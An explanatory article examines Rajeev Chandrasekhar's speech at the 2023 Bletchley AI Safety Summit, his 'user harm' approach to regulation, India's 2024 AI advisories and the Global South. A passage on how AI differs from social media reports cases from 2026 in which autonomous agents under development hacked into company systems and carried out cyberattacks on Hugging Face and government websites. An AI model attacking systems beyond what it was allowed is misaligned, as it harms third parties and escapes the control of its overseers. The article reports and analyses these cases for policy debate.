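# Rajeev Chandrasekhar's statement for India at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

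## The Bletchley summit and what Chandrasekhar said there

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister in the Indian government, spoke for India at the opening session of the AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The summit was the first global meeting of governments on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted it over two days at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site north of London. Chandrasekhar told the other delegations that governments had let social media develop faster than the laws governing it and should not do the same with AI. He also argued that many nations, not just one or two, should shape the rules for the technology.

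### The summit and its Declaration

Less than a year earlier, the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot whose abilities surprised many governments. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, called the release a "Sputnik moment" in her speech, published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. Britain's stated purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to work out the next steps for developing "frontier AI" safely. Donelan divided the dangers into four groups for the morning's discussions: threats to global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and risks from the way societies adopt AI. She conceded that there was robust debate about whether, how and when such risks would materialise.

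At the summit, "frontier AI" meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, as well as some narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next.

Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo represented the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent also attended, as did civil society groups such as Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute. President Biden, President Macron and Chancellor Scholz did not attend. *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause ‘Catastrophic’ Harm* (The New York Times, 2023) cited analysts who expected more symbolism than substance. Data Center Dynamics reported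 that Raimondo used the opening session to announce an American AI safety institute, a state-backed body for testing AI models. Věra Jourová of the European Commission described rules the European Union was preparing for generative AI.

That same morning Britain released the statement that the delegations had negotiated in advance, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to a UK government press release (2023), 28 countries and the European Union backed it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration describes how frontier AI could do great damage through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems of control, where a model's behaviour departs from what humans want. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They saw a potential for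 "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed more familiar worries about AI already in use, including bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content.

The countries made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. The New York Times observed that the document set no specific policy goals. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary from soon after the event, regretted that the text stopped at "catastrophic" and left out the possibility of human extinction, though its author would have been thrilled to get even this far six months earlier. India is on the list of endorsing countries, and the Indian press reported the endorsement at once, for instance The Hitavada in *Sunak hails Bletchley Declaration to tackle risks from AI; India endorses pact* (2023). The endorsement was political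 and did not bind India to any law or timetable.

### The minister

Chandrasekhar had come to politics from the technology business. He earned a master's degree in computer science from the Illinois Institute of Technology in 1988, then worked for three years at Intel, where he was on the team that designed the 486 processor. These details come from a biography published shortly before the summit by the ITU (2023), the United Nations telecommunications agency. After returning to India, he founded BPL Mobile, one of the country's early mobile phone companies. In 2005 he sold his stake for 1.1 billion dollars and started an investment firm, Jupiter Capital.

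Chandrasekhar entered politics in 2006. According to *Rajeev Chandrasekhar Introduction* (2024), a profile on his own website, rajeev.in, he was a Minister of State, a rank below the cabinet, from July 2021 to June 2024, with responsibility for electronics and information technology, for skill development and entrepreneurship, and for water. The profile credits him with designing the framework for India's 2023 data protection law and helping to formulate the government's AI policy. He was thus familiar with the subject, although he was the junior minister in his department. He left office after the 2024 general election, in which he stood for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party in Thiruvananthapuram, in the southern state of Kerala, and lost, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi.

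### The speech

There appears to be no public recording or full transcript of Chandrasekhar's speech. Three Indian news agencies reported it, and his ministry published a text with long quotations, which the news site Keekli reprinted as *AI Safety Summit 2023*. The ministry's text is probably the best guide to the order of his remarks, because it starts with the courtesies, as speeches do, whereas news agencies put the most quotable line first.

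On that evidence, Chandrasekhar opened with the value of international meetings such as this one, then turned immediately to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. He said Modi had argued for years that a "coalition of nations" should drive the future of technology and the institutions that regulate it. Modi, he said, also wanted those institutions to be "less episodic", meaning that they should work steadily rather than only from one meeting to the next. The Asian News International (ANI) report that ThePrint ran as *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) also puts the praise of collaboration first, but mentions the coalition only near the end.

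He then said that India's digital economy had grown from about 4.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) to about 11 per cent, and that the country was aiming for 20 per cent by the financial year 2025-26. He called AI a "kinetic enabler" of this growth. He seems not to have explained the phrase, but the context suggests fairly clearly that he meant AI would speed up growth already under way. The fullest agency report, from the Press Trust of India (PTI), published in Daily Excelsior as *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*, quotes him as calling digital technology "real bread and butter" for India. He said that AI was a big opportunity and that his government was clear about how to limit the downsides. It viewed AI, like technology in general, through a "prism" of openness, safety, trust and accountability.

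Chandrasekhar then warned governments against letting innovation get ahead of regulation again. Over the previous ten or fifteen years, he said, they had learned that this leads to toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" on the internet, by which he meant the deliberate use of online services to do harm, not military AI. His warning differed somewhat from his hosts' position. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the week before that his approach was "not to rush to regulate", and had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

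Chandrasekhar called instead for a new framework to make platforms more accountable for "user harm", his term for the injuries people suffer through online services and AI products. PTI's version includes the qualification "techno optimism notwithstanding". He applied this to both AI and the internet at large. None of the reports mentions him discussing loss of control, biological weapons or the other dangers peculiar to frontier AI, though ANI expected him to join a session later that day on the misuse of frontier models, including its consequences for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and to speak on the second day about disinformation and election security.

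ANI quotes Chandrasekhar as saying that he did not understand phrases like "AI for good", and asking: "Is there an AI for bad?" His point was that nobody should need to specify that technology ought to serve good ends. It is unclear where in the speech he said this. ANI puts the remark before the warning about social media, but the matching sentence in the ministry's text, that AI should serve only the good and the prosperity of all citizens, comes after it. The version that Keekli reprinted includes the point about serving good but leaves out the joke about "AI for bad". The remark applied to the summit's own language. Donelan had just described the meeting's task as developing AI "as a force for good", and the Declaration refers to AI "used for good and for all".

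### What became of the 20 per cent target

Chandrasekhar had already given these figures before Bletchley, in August 2023. Inc42's *Digital Economy To Contribute Over 20% To India’s GDP By 2026* reported him as saying that the digital economy made up 4 to 4.5 per cent of GDP in 2014 and 11 per cent at the time, and would make up more than 20 per cent by 2026.

India missed the target by a wide margin. The government's study, which the Press Information Bureau summarised in *Future Ready* (2025), put the share at 11.74 per cent in 2022-23, which supports the minister's "about 11 per cent". But the same study moved the date for reaching one-fifth to 2029-30. Its projection for 2024-25 was only 13.42 per cent, according to IndBiz's *India's digital economy to outpace national growth by 2030* (2025). In March 2026, two weeks before the financial year 2025-26 ended, S. Krishnan, the top civil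 servant in Chandrasekhar's old ministry, said that the share was about 13 per cent and would come close to 20 per cent by 2030, according to Rediff's *Digital Economy to Contribute 20% to India's GDP by 2030* (2026). Three months later, the Press Information Bureau's *The Digital India* (2026) gave a range of 12 to 14 per cent and a forecast of one-fifth "over the next decade".

The target was out of reach even at the growth rate the minister claimed. He told the summit that India's digital and innovation economy was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of the economy. If the rest grew by 11.8 per cent a year, the Press Information Bureau's figure for the whole economy over the preceding decade, a digital economy that started at 11 per cent of GDP would have reached between 16 and 18 per cent after three years. Actual growth was probably slower. The Bureau puts growth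 in the core digital industries at 17.3 per cent a year, about one and a half times the general rate, although it expects digital platforms to grow by about 30 per cent.

These percentages may not all measure the same thing. Rediff describes Krishnan's 13 per cent as covering information technology, the services that depend on it, and electronics. The official study uses a wider definition that adds online platforms and the digital part of banking, retail and education. Without those additions, its figure for 2022-23 would have been nearer 8 per cent. The reports of the Bletchley speech do not include the method behind the 4.5 per cent starting figure, so part of the apparent rise since 2014 could be due to differences in definition. Definitions do not explain the shortfall, however, because no official figure for the years around 2025-26 comes near 20 per cent.

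### Where the reports of the speech disagree

Chandrasekhar's speech has no transcript, but the reports of it agree on its substance, and many of their sentences match almost word for word. They differ in a few places, and two of these differences affect what he can be taken to have argued.

Chandrasekhar almost certainly used the word "weaponisation", although the ministry's text, as Keekli reprinted it, has only "toxicity and misinformation". PTI and ANI both include the word, as does the Indo-Asian News Service (IANS) in the report that DT Next ran as *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023). The three agencies may not be independent sources. ANI and IANS both write that AI will help growth and "governments", where PTI and the ministry have the more sensible "governance", and a shared error of this kind suggests a shared source. But The New York Times, which had no obvious reason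 to rely on an Indian agency, also quotes "weaponization". The ministry's wording is weaker evidence because it reads like a tidied version of speech. EPR Magazine, in *India prioritises AI safety in global collaboration at Bletchley Park* (2023), printed the same material in yet other words, so at least one outlet felt free to rewrite it. Why the ministry's text lacks the word is unclear, but simple shortening would explain it, since the passage on user harm is also missing.

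The other disagreement is about who should be accountable. ANI reports that Chandrasekhar called for greater accountability "of those who use the platform", which would put the burden on the public. PTI reports that he called for greater accountability of platforms for the safety of "all those who use their platforms", and IANS has almost the same wording. PTI's version is plainly the right one. ANI's looks like a transcription error, since dropping a few words from the middle of PTI's sentence leaves something very like it. It also conflicts with the rest of ANI's report, where platforms and innovators "must demonstrate accountability". On the second day of the summit, Chandrasekhar named "accountability for platforms" as one of India's guiding principles, in an official text published by IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal.

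PTI's report is not always the most accurate. It has "charge" where the other reports have "chart", and it omits the remark about less episodic institutions, which only the ministry's text preserves in full. But it seems to have recorded one phrase better than the others. In PTI's report, platforms and innovators should show accountability "under the law" to the people who use their products. IANS prints "accountability and the law", which makes little sense, and ANI turns the phrase into a duty to "uphold the law". If PTI heard correctly, Chandrasekhar was asking for companies to be legally accountable to their users, not merely to behave well.

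## Weaponisation, user harm and the lesson he drew from social media

Chandrasekhar's case for regulating AI was an argument from experience. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. For ten to fifteen years governments let innovation on the internet get ahead of regulation.
2. Because of this, toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation spread, above all through social media.
3. AI will go the same way if governments treat it the same way.
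4. Governments should therefore make the companies that build and run AI answer to the law for harm to users, and should do so early.

He made the claims about the past in almost these words, according to the agency report in Daily Excelsior. He assumed that AI is like social media, and most of the difficulty is in that assumption.

Chandrasekhar had been making a version of this argument for about a year. At a meeting in Tokyo where India took the chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, he said that user harm and criminality were proliferating online and asked members for common rules to make the internet and AI safer, according to Businessworld's *MoS Chandrasekhar Calls For Common Framework Of Rules And Guidelines*. Businessworld's *Digital India Act Will Harmonise Everything Going On Tech* reports that in May 2023 he called the weaponisation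 of misinformation a major concern and AI-made deepfakes an added catalyst. He was extending an argument about internet safety to AI rather than starting from what the newest models could do.

### Did late regulation cause the harms?

India does not fit well with the claim that the law lagged behind. Its Information Technology Act dates from 2000, before the large social networks existed, and rules issued under the Act in 2021 place duties on "intermediaries", the legal term for companies that carry or host other people's content. Chandrasekhar relied on these laws. In April 2023 he assured the upper house of Parliament that intermediaries had a specific obligation to safeguard users (Bhattacharjee, 2023, *Rules on AI cast specific obligation on intermediaries for safeguarding users*). In a written answer to the lower house five weeks after Bletchley, he said that the Act and the rules already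 formed a framework to protect citizens from "user harms" (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology [MeitY], 2023, *Problems Arising by the Use of AI*).

So India already had, at least on paper, much of what he asked for in England, but the harms still occurred. He told the summit that India, with over 800 million people online, had seen "very real harms" from deepfakes and disinformation, according to the ministry release reprinted as India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023). That December, he came close to conceding that regulation had not prevented such harms. He told a conference in Bengaluru that social media had brought toxicity and crime "notwithstanding any country having great rules and laws and regulations", as the news site Storyboard18 reported.

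In March 2024 his ministry, MeitY, wrote to companies in *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) that they were failing to carry out duties they already had. If that is right, the problem was at least partly that companies ignored the rules and the state did not enforce them. The lesson for AI would then be different, since passing a law early would not help much if nobody enforced it.

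The best version of Chandrasekhar's claim is probably that India's existing law was the wrong one. *Proposed Digital India Act* (2023), MeitY's presentation on a planned successor to the 2000 Act, includes an annex on the old Act's limitations. The presentation lists user harm among the problems the internet had created, alongside hate speech, fake news, radicalisation, "organised information wars" and unfair trade practices. Legislators in 2000 could hardly have anticipated all this, and in that sense innovation did get ahead of regulation.

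The claim that late regulation caused the problems on the ministry's list is a reasonable conjecture, but his statement did not establish it. Those problems have more than one cause. People who organise an information war, for example, mean to do harm, and stricter duties on platforms can make their work harder without removing the motive. Chandrasekhar also offered no comparison with a country that had regulated early and fared better.

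### How far AI resembles social media

The comparison works well for deepfakes and other synthetic media. A faked video of a politician does its damage by circulating on the same platforms as everything else. A summit roundtable that Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired, on frontier AI's effects on society, including online safety and election disruption, reached a similar view. According to the UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), the participants wanted governments to make better use of existing tools and to clarify how existing rules apply. They also wanted to build on known solutions in "trust and safety", the technology industry's name for its work against abuse.

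The comparison with social media works much less well for dangers that come from what a model can do. If someone asks a model for help in designing a pathogen, they post nothing for other users to see, and the eventual victims may never have heard of the product. A platform can take down a harmful post, but, as the roundtable on unpredictable advances noted, nobody can withdraw an open-access model with dangerous abilities after its release. The harms of social media also built up over years in plain view, so governments could learn from them, however slowly, whereas a biological attack would not give them that time.

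Events in 2026 produced an even harder case. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments that led to cyberattacks on the firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies were still developing or testing the models and had not released them to the public, so there was no platform in Chandrasekhar's sense and no user. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must cover the development process itself. The 2023 roundtable on loss of control described AI systems as relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and had little ability to act in the world, but that description is now out of date.

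These differences strengthen Chandrasekhar's case for acting early, because with some dangers the first evidence of harm would be the disaster itself. But they weaken the case for his remedy. Making a company answer to its users does little about a danger that arises before the product has users, or that affects people who never use it. To address such dangers, governments would need something more like testing before release and rules for laboratories.

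### User harm and the misuse of frontier AI

Chandrasekhar used the term "user harm" constantly but seems never to have defined it formally. His examples included misinformation, deepfakes, abuse, fraud and other crime. He wanted to protect the "Digital Nagrik", or digital citizen. In June 2023 he said that India would regulate AI, like any technology, "through the prism of user harm", and he dated this philosophy to 2014, according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). He told a press conference that AI would either mitigate user harm or "not be allowed to operate" (Jose, *India Will Regulate AI, Says MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, 2023).

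The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out two main concerns: misuse, such as a bad actor getting help from AI with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control. The government said that it did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought that other international bodies and national governments could deal with them best. The organisers had therefore largely left the harm that most concerned Chandrasekhar to other forums, although the final programme made some room for it.

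The two sides came closest on misuse, because in both cases a person deliberately uses a technology to harm others. The Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne chaired the roundtable on it. The roundtable summaries record the view that GPT-4 and similar systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Participants expected the danger to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. They welcomed the safeguards companies had begun to add, but said governments had to act too, especially on testing.

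It is uncertain whether Chandrasekhar took part in this roundtable. ThePrint's *UK hosts world's first AI safety summit, calls for global tie-ups* carried ANI's prediction that he would, which came from his ministry's announcement, reprinted in India Education Diary's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar to participate in two-day "AI Safety Summit 2023"* (2023). The ministry's later account described his sessions on the second day and his meetings with four other governments, but did not mention the roundtable. The British summary names only the chair.

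A criminal can clone a voice to cheat a pensioner without a frontier model, so a policy limited to the most advanced systems may overlook the crime. The term "user harm" covers that case, but it fits badly where the victims have no connection with the product, as in an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. *AI Governance in India* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a write-up of a discussion in New Delhi three weeks after the summit, places AI's harms at three levels: the hardware, the underlying model, and the application that people use. Tampering with training data, for example, belongs to the model level. User harm becomes visible mainly in the application, so a regulator who looks only there may find a fault in the model late.

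In November 2023 the evidence arguably supported Chandrasekhar. Deepfakes were already hurting people in India, whereas the experts at the misuse roundtable could say only that AI made serious attacks slightly easier. The balance of evidence has since shifted. Barrett describes a report, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, on criminals and state-sponsored groups who had used its models in work on bombs and deadly pathogens. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) collects headlines from the report, including one about a possible attempt to make biological weapons, which Anthropic had blocked, and another about an effort by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, to build ballistic missiles.

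### "Demonising" AI and regulating it

On 3 November 2023, two days after his speech, Chandrasekhar told reporters back in New Delhi that India had always argued that innovation must not get ahead of regulation. He said India had also proposed at the summit that governments should not demonise technology "to a point that we regulate it out of existence". DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* (2023) reports both remarks. The newspaper Mint based its headline on the second, in Das (2023), *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*.

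In Bengaluru the following month, he spoke more strongly both for AI and for regulating it. He praised governments for moving from abstract talk to a detailed focus on safety, but said they had overcorrected and were "creating a narrative that is demonising AI". He called AI the greatest invention of the age, but also said that "we must move away from light touch regulation" and that "the self-regulation train left the station many months or even years ago". According to Storyboard18, he claimed to have made the point about demonising AI at Bletchley. The reports of his opening speech contain nothing so critical of the summit, so if he did say it there, it was probably in one of the closed sessions.

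These statements are mostly consistent, though they seem to conflict. Chandrasekhar distinguished the technology from the conduct of the companies that sell it, so he could admire AI while distrusting its makers. He had said in May 2023 that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies and that India would regulate AI only through user harm, according to Businessworld's *MoS Chandrasekhar Says AI Will Be Regulated Only To Prevent User Harm*. On this view, a company needs no permission to build a model but is legally accountable if the model injures people.

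His views can conflict on timing. Taken literally, "Innovation must not get ahead of regulation" means that rules come before the product, but a duty that begins with harm to users lets the product come first. He could satisfy both views on deepfakes, because governments already knew the harm and could write the rule in advance. If a model had a new and poorly understood ability, he would have had to choose between letting companies release it and holding it back on suspicion, and holding it back is close to what he called demonising. He had also just endorsed, on India's behalf, a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm. That warning is a reason for precaution, which has little place in a theory based on user harm.

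### From no AI law to government permission, and back

The Indian government also struggled with this choice. On 5 April 2023, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above Chandrasekhar at MeitY, told Parliament in writing that the government was not considering a law on AI or planning to regulate its growth (Business Standard, *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth*). Two months later, Chandrasekhar promised to regulate AI on the basis of user harm. AsiaGlobal Online's *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* called this a U-turn and wrote that India had swung "between extremes". Sharma and colleagues said more mildly that India's stance had sometimes appeared to waver.

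The shift was smaller than it looked. Vaishnaw had ruled out regulating the growth of AI, but he had not ruled out regulating the harm it might cause. Two days before he spoke, Chandrasekhar had told the upper house about the duties that platforms already had. The main changes by June were the emphasis and the plan to put AI under the proposed Digital India Act.

The advisory that MeitY sent platforms on 1 March 2024 was a real departure. It covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, a category the ministry did not define. Anyone offering such a model to users in India had to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and label its output as possibly unreliable. Platforms also had to ensure that AI did not produce unlawful content, discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry gave them fifteen days to report what they had done, and warned of prosecution.

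The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connected the advisory to the coming general election and to an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist about the prime minister. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, Chandrasekhar then wrote on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to startups. The text does not support his claim, since it is addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms".

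Two weeks later, on 15 March, the ministry issued a revised advisory that dropped the requirements for permission and a status report, according to the law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*. Companies could now release an unreliable model as long as they told users that its output might be wrong. The ministry widened other demands. Platforms now had to keep out content that was unlawful under any Indian law, not just the information technology rules, and their labels had to identify anyone who had altered a deepfake as well as the person who first made it. JSA complained that it was still unclear what counted as "unreliable" and doubted that the advisory was enforceable. IAPP pointed out that such advisories are not binding rules in Indian law.

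Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the withdrawal as a sign of agility. It was quick, but the ministry had probably not thought the matter through. It demanded permission for untested models without describing a test, and left its junior minister to explain on social media whom it meant. For two weeks India applied the lesson from social media literally and put regulation ahead of innovation. Experts objected that this would stifle startups, and the government returned to labels and liability, which is much closer to what Chandrasekhar had been advocating all along. Even the stricter version was about user harm, covering unreliable answers, bias, deepfakes and elections, and did not mention biological weapons or losing control of a model.

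### His article of September 2026

More than two years after leaving office, Chandrasekhar returned to the subject in the Malayalam newspaper Metro Vaartha. His article, *എഐയ്ക്കൊപ്പം വളരണം, സൈബർ സുരക്ഷയും* ("As AI grows, so must cybersecurity") (Chandrasekhar, 2026), started from Anthropic's report on misuse and listed disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and the abuse of biological research. The last is one of the frontier dangers missing from reports of his 2023 speech. He also wrote that AI's risks now reached beyond personal privacy to national security and democracy.

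His main worry was still disinformation. He said a handful of people can connect AI to other software to write false material, turn it into video and spread it through many accounts at once. One person can produce hundreds of fakes, he said, and ordinary readers will find it harder to tell them from real news. He noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had voiced concern about AI.

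He wrote that the question was whether laws and safety systems were growing along with AI, not whether to stop its growth. He argued that voluntary standards would not be enough, and asked for clear laws, accountable institutions and procedures to check that companies meet safety standards. This is his 2023 argument with the checks added, an important addition because a government can carry them out before anyone is harmed. He still wrote about AI as a tool that people misuse. A law against misuse would have done nothing about the models that attacked Hugging Face while companies were still testing them, but an inspection of how those companies ran their tests might have.

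## Who should write the rules: a coalition of nations and the Global South

India can regulate the AI products that foreign companies offer its people, as it tried to do in March 2024, but it has little influence on how those companies build and test their models. The second idea in Chandrasekhar's speech, which came from Modi, is relevant to that problem. In the ministry's text, as Keekli reprinted it, a "coalition of nations" rather than one or two countries was to drive innovation and partnerships as well as the institutions that regulate technology.

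Chandrasekhar does not name the one or two countries in any report of the speech. He presumably meant the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. He also seems not to have explained who would belong to the coalition or what its members would decide together.

Governments can agree to write rules together, but they cannot share innovation in the same way because it depends on where the companies, chips and researchers are. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, participants pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel the effects of its use. The best argument for Chandrasekhar's coalition is probably that people affected by a technology have some claim to help govern it, even if their country does not make it.

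A series of summits is a poor substitute for the "less episodic and much more sustained" institutions Chandrasekhar asked for. The Bletchley delegations planned a small virtual summit within six months, co-hosted by South Korea, and a full one in France a year later. Their main continuing project was a report on the science of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from the participating countries. Chandrasekhar put his hopes in GPAI, which could work between meetings because it had a secretariat and expert centres.

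### All nations, like-minded nations or democracies

Chandrasekhar described different groups of countries at different times. In the opening session he wanted AI to bring progress to citizens "across all countries", and on the second day he invited all nations to two meetings in India. "All nations" includes China, but in both cases he was talking about who should benefit or who might attend, not who should write the rules.

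He spoke more often of "like-minded" countries. He told Dara Calleary, an Irish minister of state, that like-minded nations would play a key role in harnessing AI for the global good. In his statement on the second day, which India Education Diary reprinted, he saw a growing consensus among like-minded countries "who share the principle of using AI for the greater good". China fits that description, since it signed the Bletchley Declaration and its delegation called for "developing AI for good", according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Diplomats usually use the term more narrowly. On the day of Chandrasekhar's statement, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, used "like-minded governments" for a group that excluded both China and India.

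Chandrasekhar described a narrower group when speaking with Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation. He called for a consensus on the "do's and don'ts of AI among democratic nations", and for an institutional framework between countries to set guardrails for platforms. By any ordinary definition of "democratic", this excludes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had signed the Declaration. It was also his most specific proposal, because it gave the group a task.

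These remarks are consistent if everyone shares the benefits of AI while democracies write the rules for platforms. But Chandrasekhar never set out such an arrangement, and he may just have chosen his words to suit the person he was talking to.

Which countries should write the rules depends on the danger. Democracies could agree on platform accountability without China, and probably more easily, given how tightly the Chinese government controls online speech. They could do much less alone about a Chinese model that helped someone make a weapon. Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI safety had to start with "all the world's leading AI powers", and many participants at Bletchley agreed that frontier risks required countries to look beyond their usual groupings. India later took this broader approach at its own summit in February 2026, where both the United States and China signed the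 declaration, Gulf Daily News reported.

### The second day at Bletchley

On 2 November Chandrasekhar took part in two ministerial round tables on future collaboration. Donelan chaired the first, on frontier AI risks and election disinformation. According to the UK government's summaries, ministers wanted an inclusive approach that drew on existing bodies such as GPAI, and some worried about deepfakes in coming elections. Donelan and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the second, on AI's opportunities. Chandrasekhar spoke there about using AI to improve public services, which is also the first benefit listed in the UK summary. The summaries do not attribute remarks to individual ministers, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from him.

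He also held four bilateral meetings over the two days. He and Viscount Camrose, Britain's AI minister, discussed user harm and promised to work together for "tangible progress" in the coming months. He talked with Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, about skills, semiconductors and cybersecurity. The other two meetings were with van Huffelen and Calleary. The Indian ministry reported no formal agreement from any of the meetings.

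The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the relationships officials formed around the summit were arguably as consequential as its commitments. Chandrasekhar's case offers a little evidence for this. Camrose came to New Delhi that December and shared a stage with him and Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice minister. The ministry's account of their conversation, in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), covers research spending and a "sandbox", a controlled setting for trying out AI, but does not mention joint work on user harm.

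Chandrasekhar issued invitations to the GPAI summit and an India AI summit, both planned for December 2023. The GPAI summit took place from 12 to 14 December. The India AI summit seems to have been postponed, since India held its Global IndiaAI Summit on 3 and 4 July 2024, according to Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit*.

### The statement on safety testing

On the summit's second day, while Chandrasekhar was at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments reached what Sunak called a "landmark agreement" on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list does not include India or China.

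The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models companies develop in their countries. These evaluators should test the models before and after release for abilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Depending on their circumstances, the governments planned to invest in public bodies able to do this testing, and to work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards. They also planned to share results, when it was safe, with other countries where the model would be used. Each government would act under its own laws.

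Under this arrangement, the country where a company develops a model oversees the testing, and the countries where people use the model may receive the results. India would mostly have been in the second group. The parties left such countries free to protect their own citizens and said they would look, "as appropriate", to help developing countries build their own testing capabilities.

Sunak did explain China's absence. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues at Reuters reported that he thought Britain had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, because British policy was to engage with China where possible while protecting against risks. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* adds that Britain described the second day's meetings as for a small group of countries "with shared values". Neither Sunak nor the Indian ministry appears to have explained why India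 was not a party.

The testing group was already a "coalition of nations" in the literal sense, since it comprised ten countries and the European Union rather than one or two countries, but it had no member from South Asia, Africa or Latin America. To object to that, Chandrasekhar also needed to say which countries a coalition must include, which he did six weeks later in New Delhi.

### How the Global South came in

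The main reports of the opening speech do not contain the phrase "Global South", the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China spoke up for these countries more directly. Wu Zhaohui told the summit that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have more representation in governing AI.

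Chandrasekhar's first recorded use of the term "Global South" at Bletchley is in the ministry's account of his meeting with Husic. He said that since the G20 summit, which India had hosted that September, the world had increasingly recognised the technological potential of India and the Global South. The remark was more promotion than diplomacy, and he made no request.

The Bletchley Declaration addresses developing countries in one cautious sentence. Its signatories welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", meaning the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern the technology. They also agreed that international collaboration should try to involve a broad range of partners, "as appropriate". They did not promise developing countries money, computing power or a seat on any body. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only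 African signatories. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others separately announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

Modi opened the GPAI summit on 12 December 2023 by arguing that the Global South would accept AI if it realised it had a crucial role in developing the technology, according to the speech published on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA. The next day, Chandrasekhar told a briefing that GPAI would focus on including countries from the Global South and on making AI platforms and their benefits available to people there, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

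Chandrasekhar combined the two ideas in remarks that appeared on 14 December in Lokmat Times' *India for inclusion of Global South as world shapes future of AI* (2023). He said the future of AI "should not be left to one or two countries alone" and that countries of the Global South had to be part of shaping it. At Bletchley he had made the first point without specifying which countries should take part.

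Chandrasekhar wanted both access to AI and a say in its rules, and did not say which mattered more. These are separate demands, because a country can receive useful AI tools without any vote on how companies test them, or have a seat on an international body and still lack chips.

### Was India the chair of GPAI?

At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar said that India had taken a leadership stand on AI "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI, but India did not become lead chair until 2024. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists Japan as lead chair for 2023, India as incoming chair and France as outgoing chair. In his December speech, Modi greeted Yoshida as the "Outgoing Chair" and looked forward to India presiding the following year. The British summary of the Bletchley summit likewise welcomed India's "upcoming Chairmanship".

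The confusion goes back to November 2022. GPAI's members had elected India with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, and the ministry announced that India would take over the chair for 2022-23, as reported in Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23*. But Swarajya's *After taking over G20 presidency, India to assume the chair* shows that Japan was lead chair that year and India was incoming chair, so the Tokyo handover put India next in line. At the close of the December 2023 summit, the ministry was still calling India "the Chair", in a release that also named Yoshida as the outgoing chair.

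The error is small, because India had won the election and was about to host the members, but it makes India's leadership sound more established than it was.

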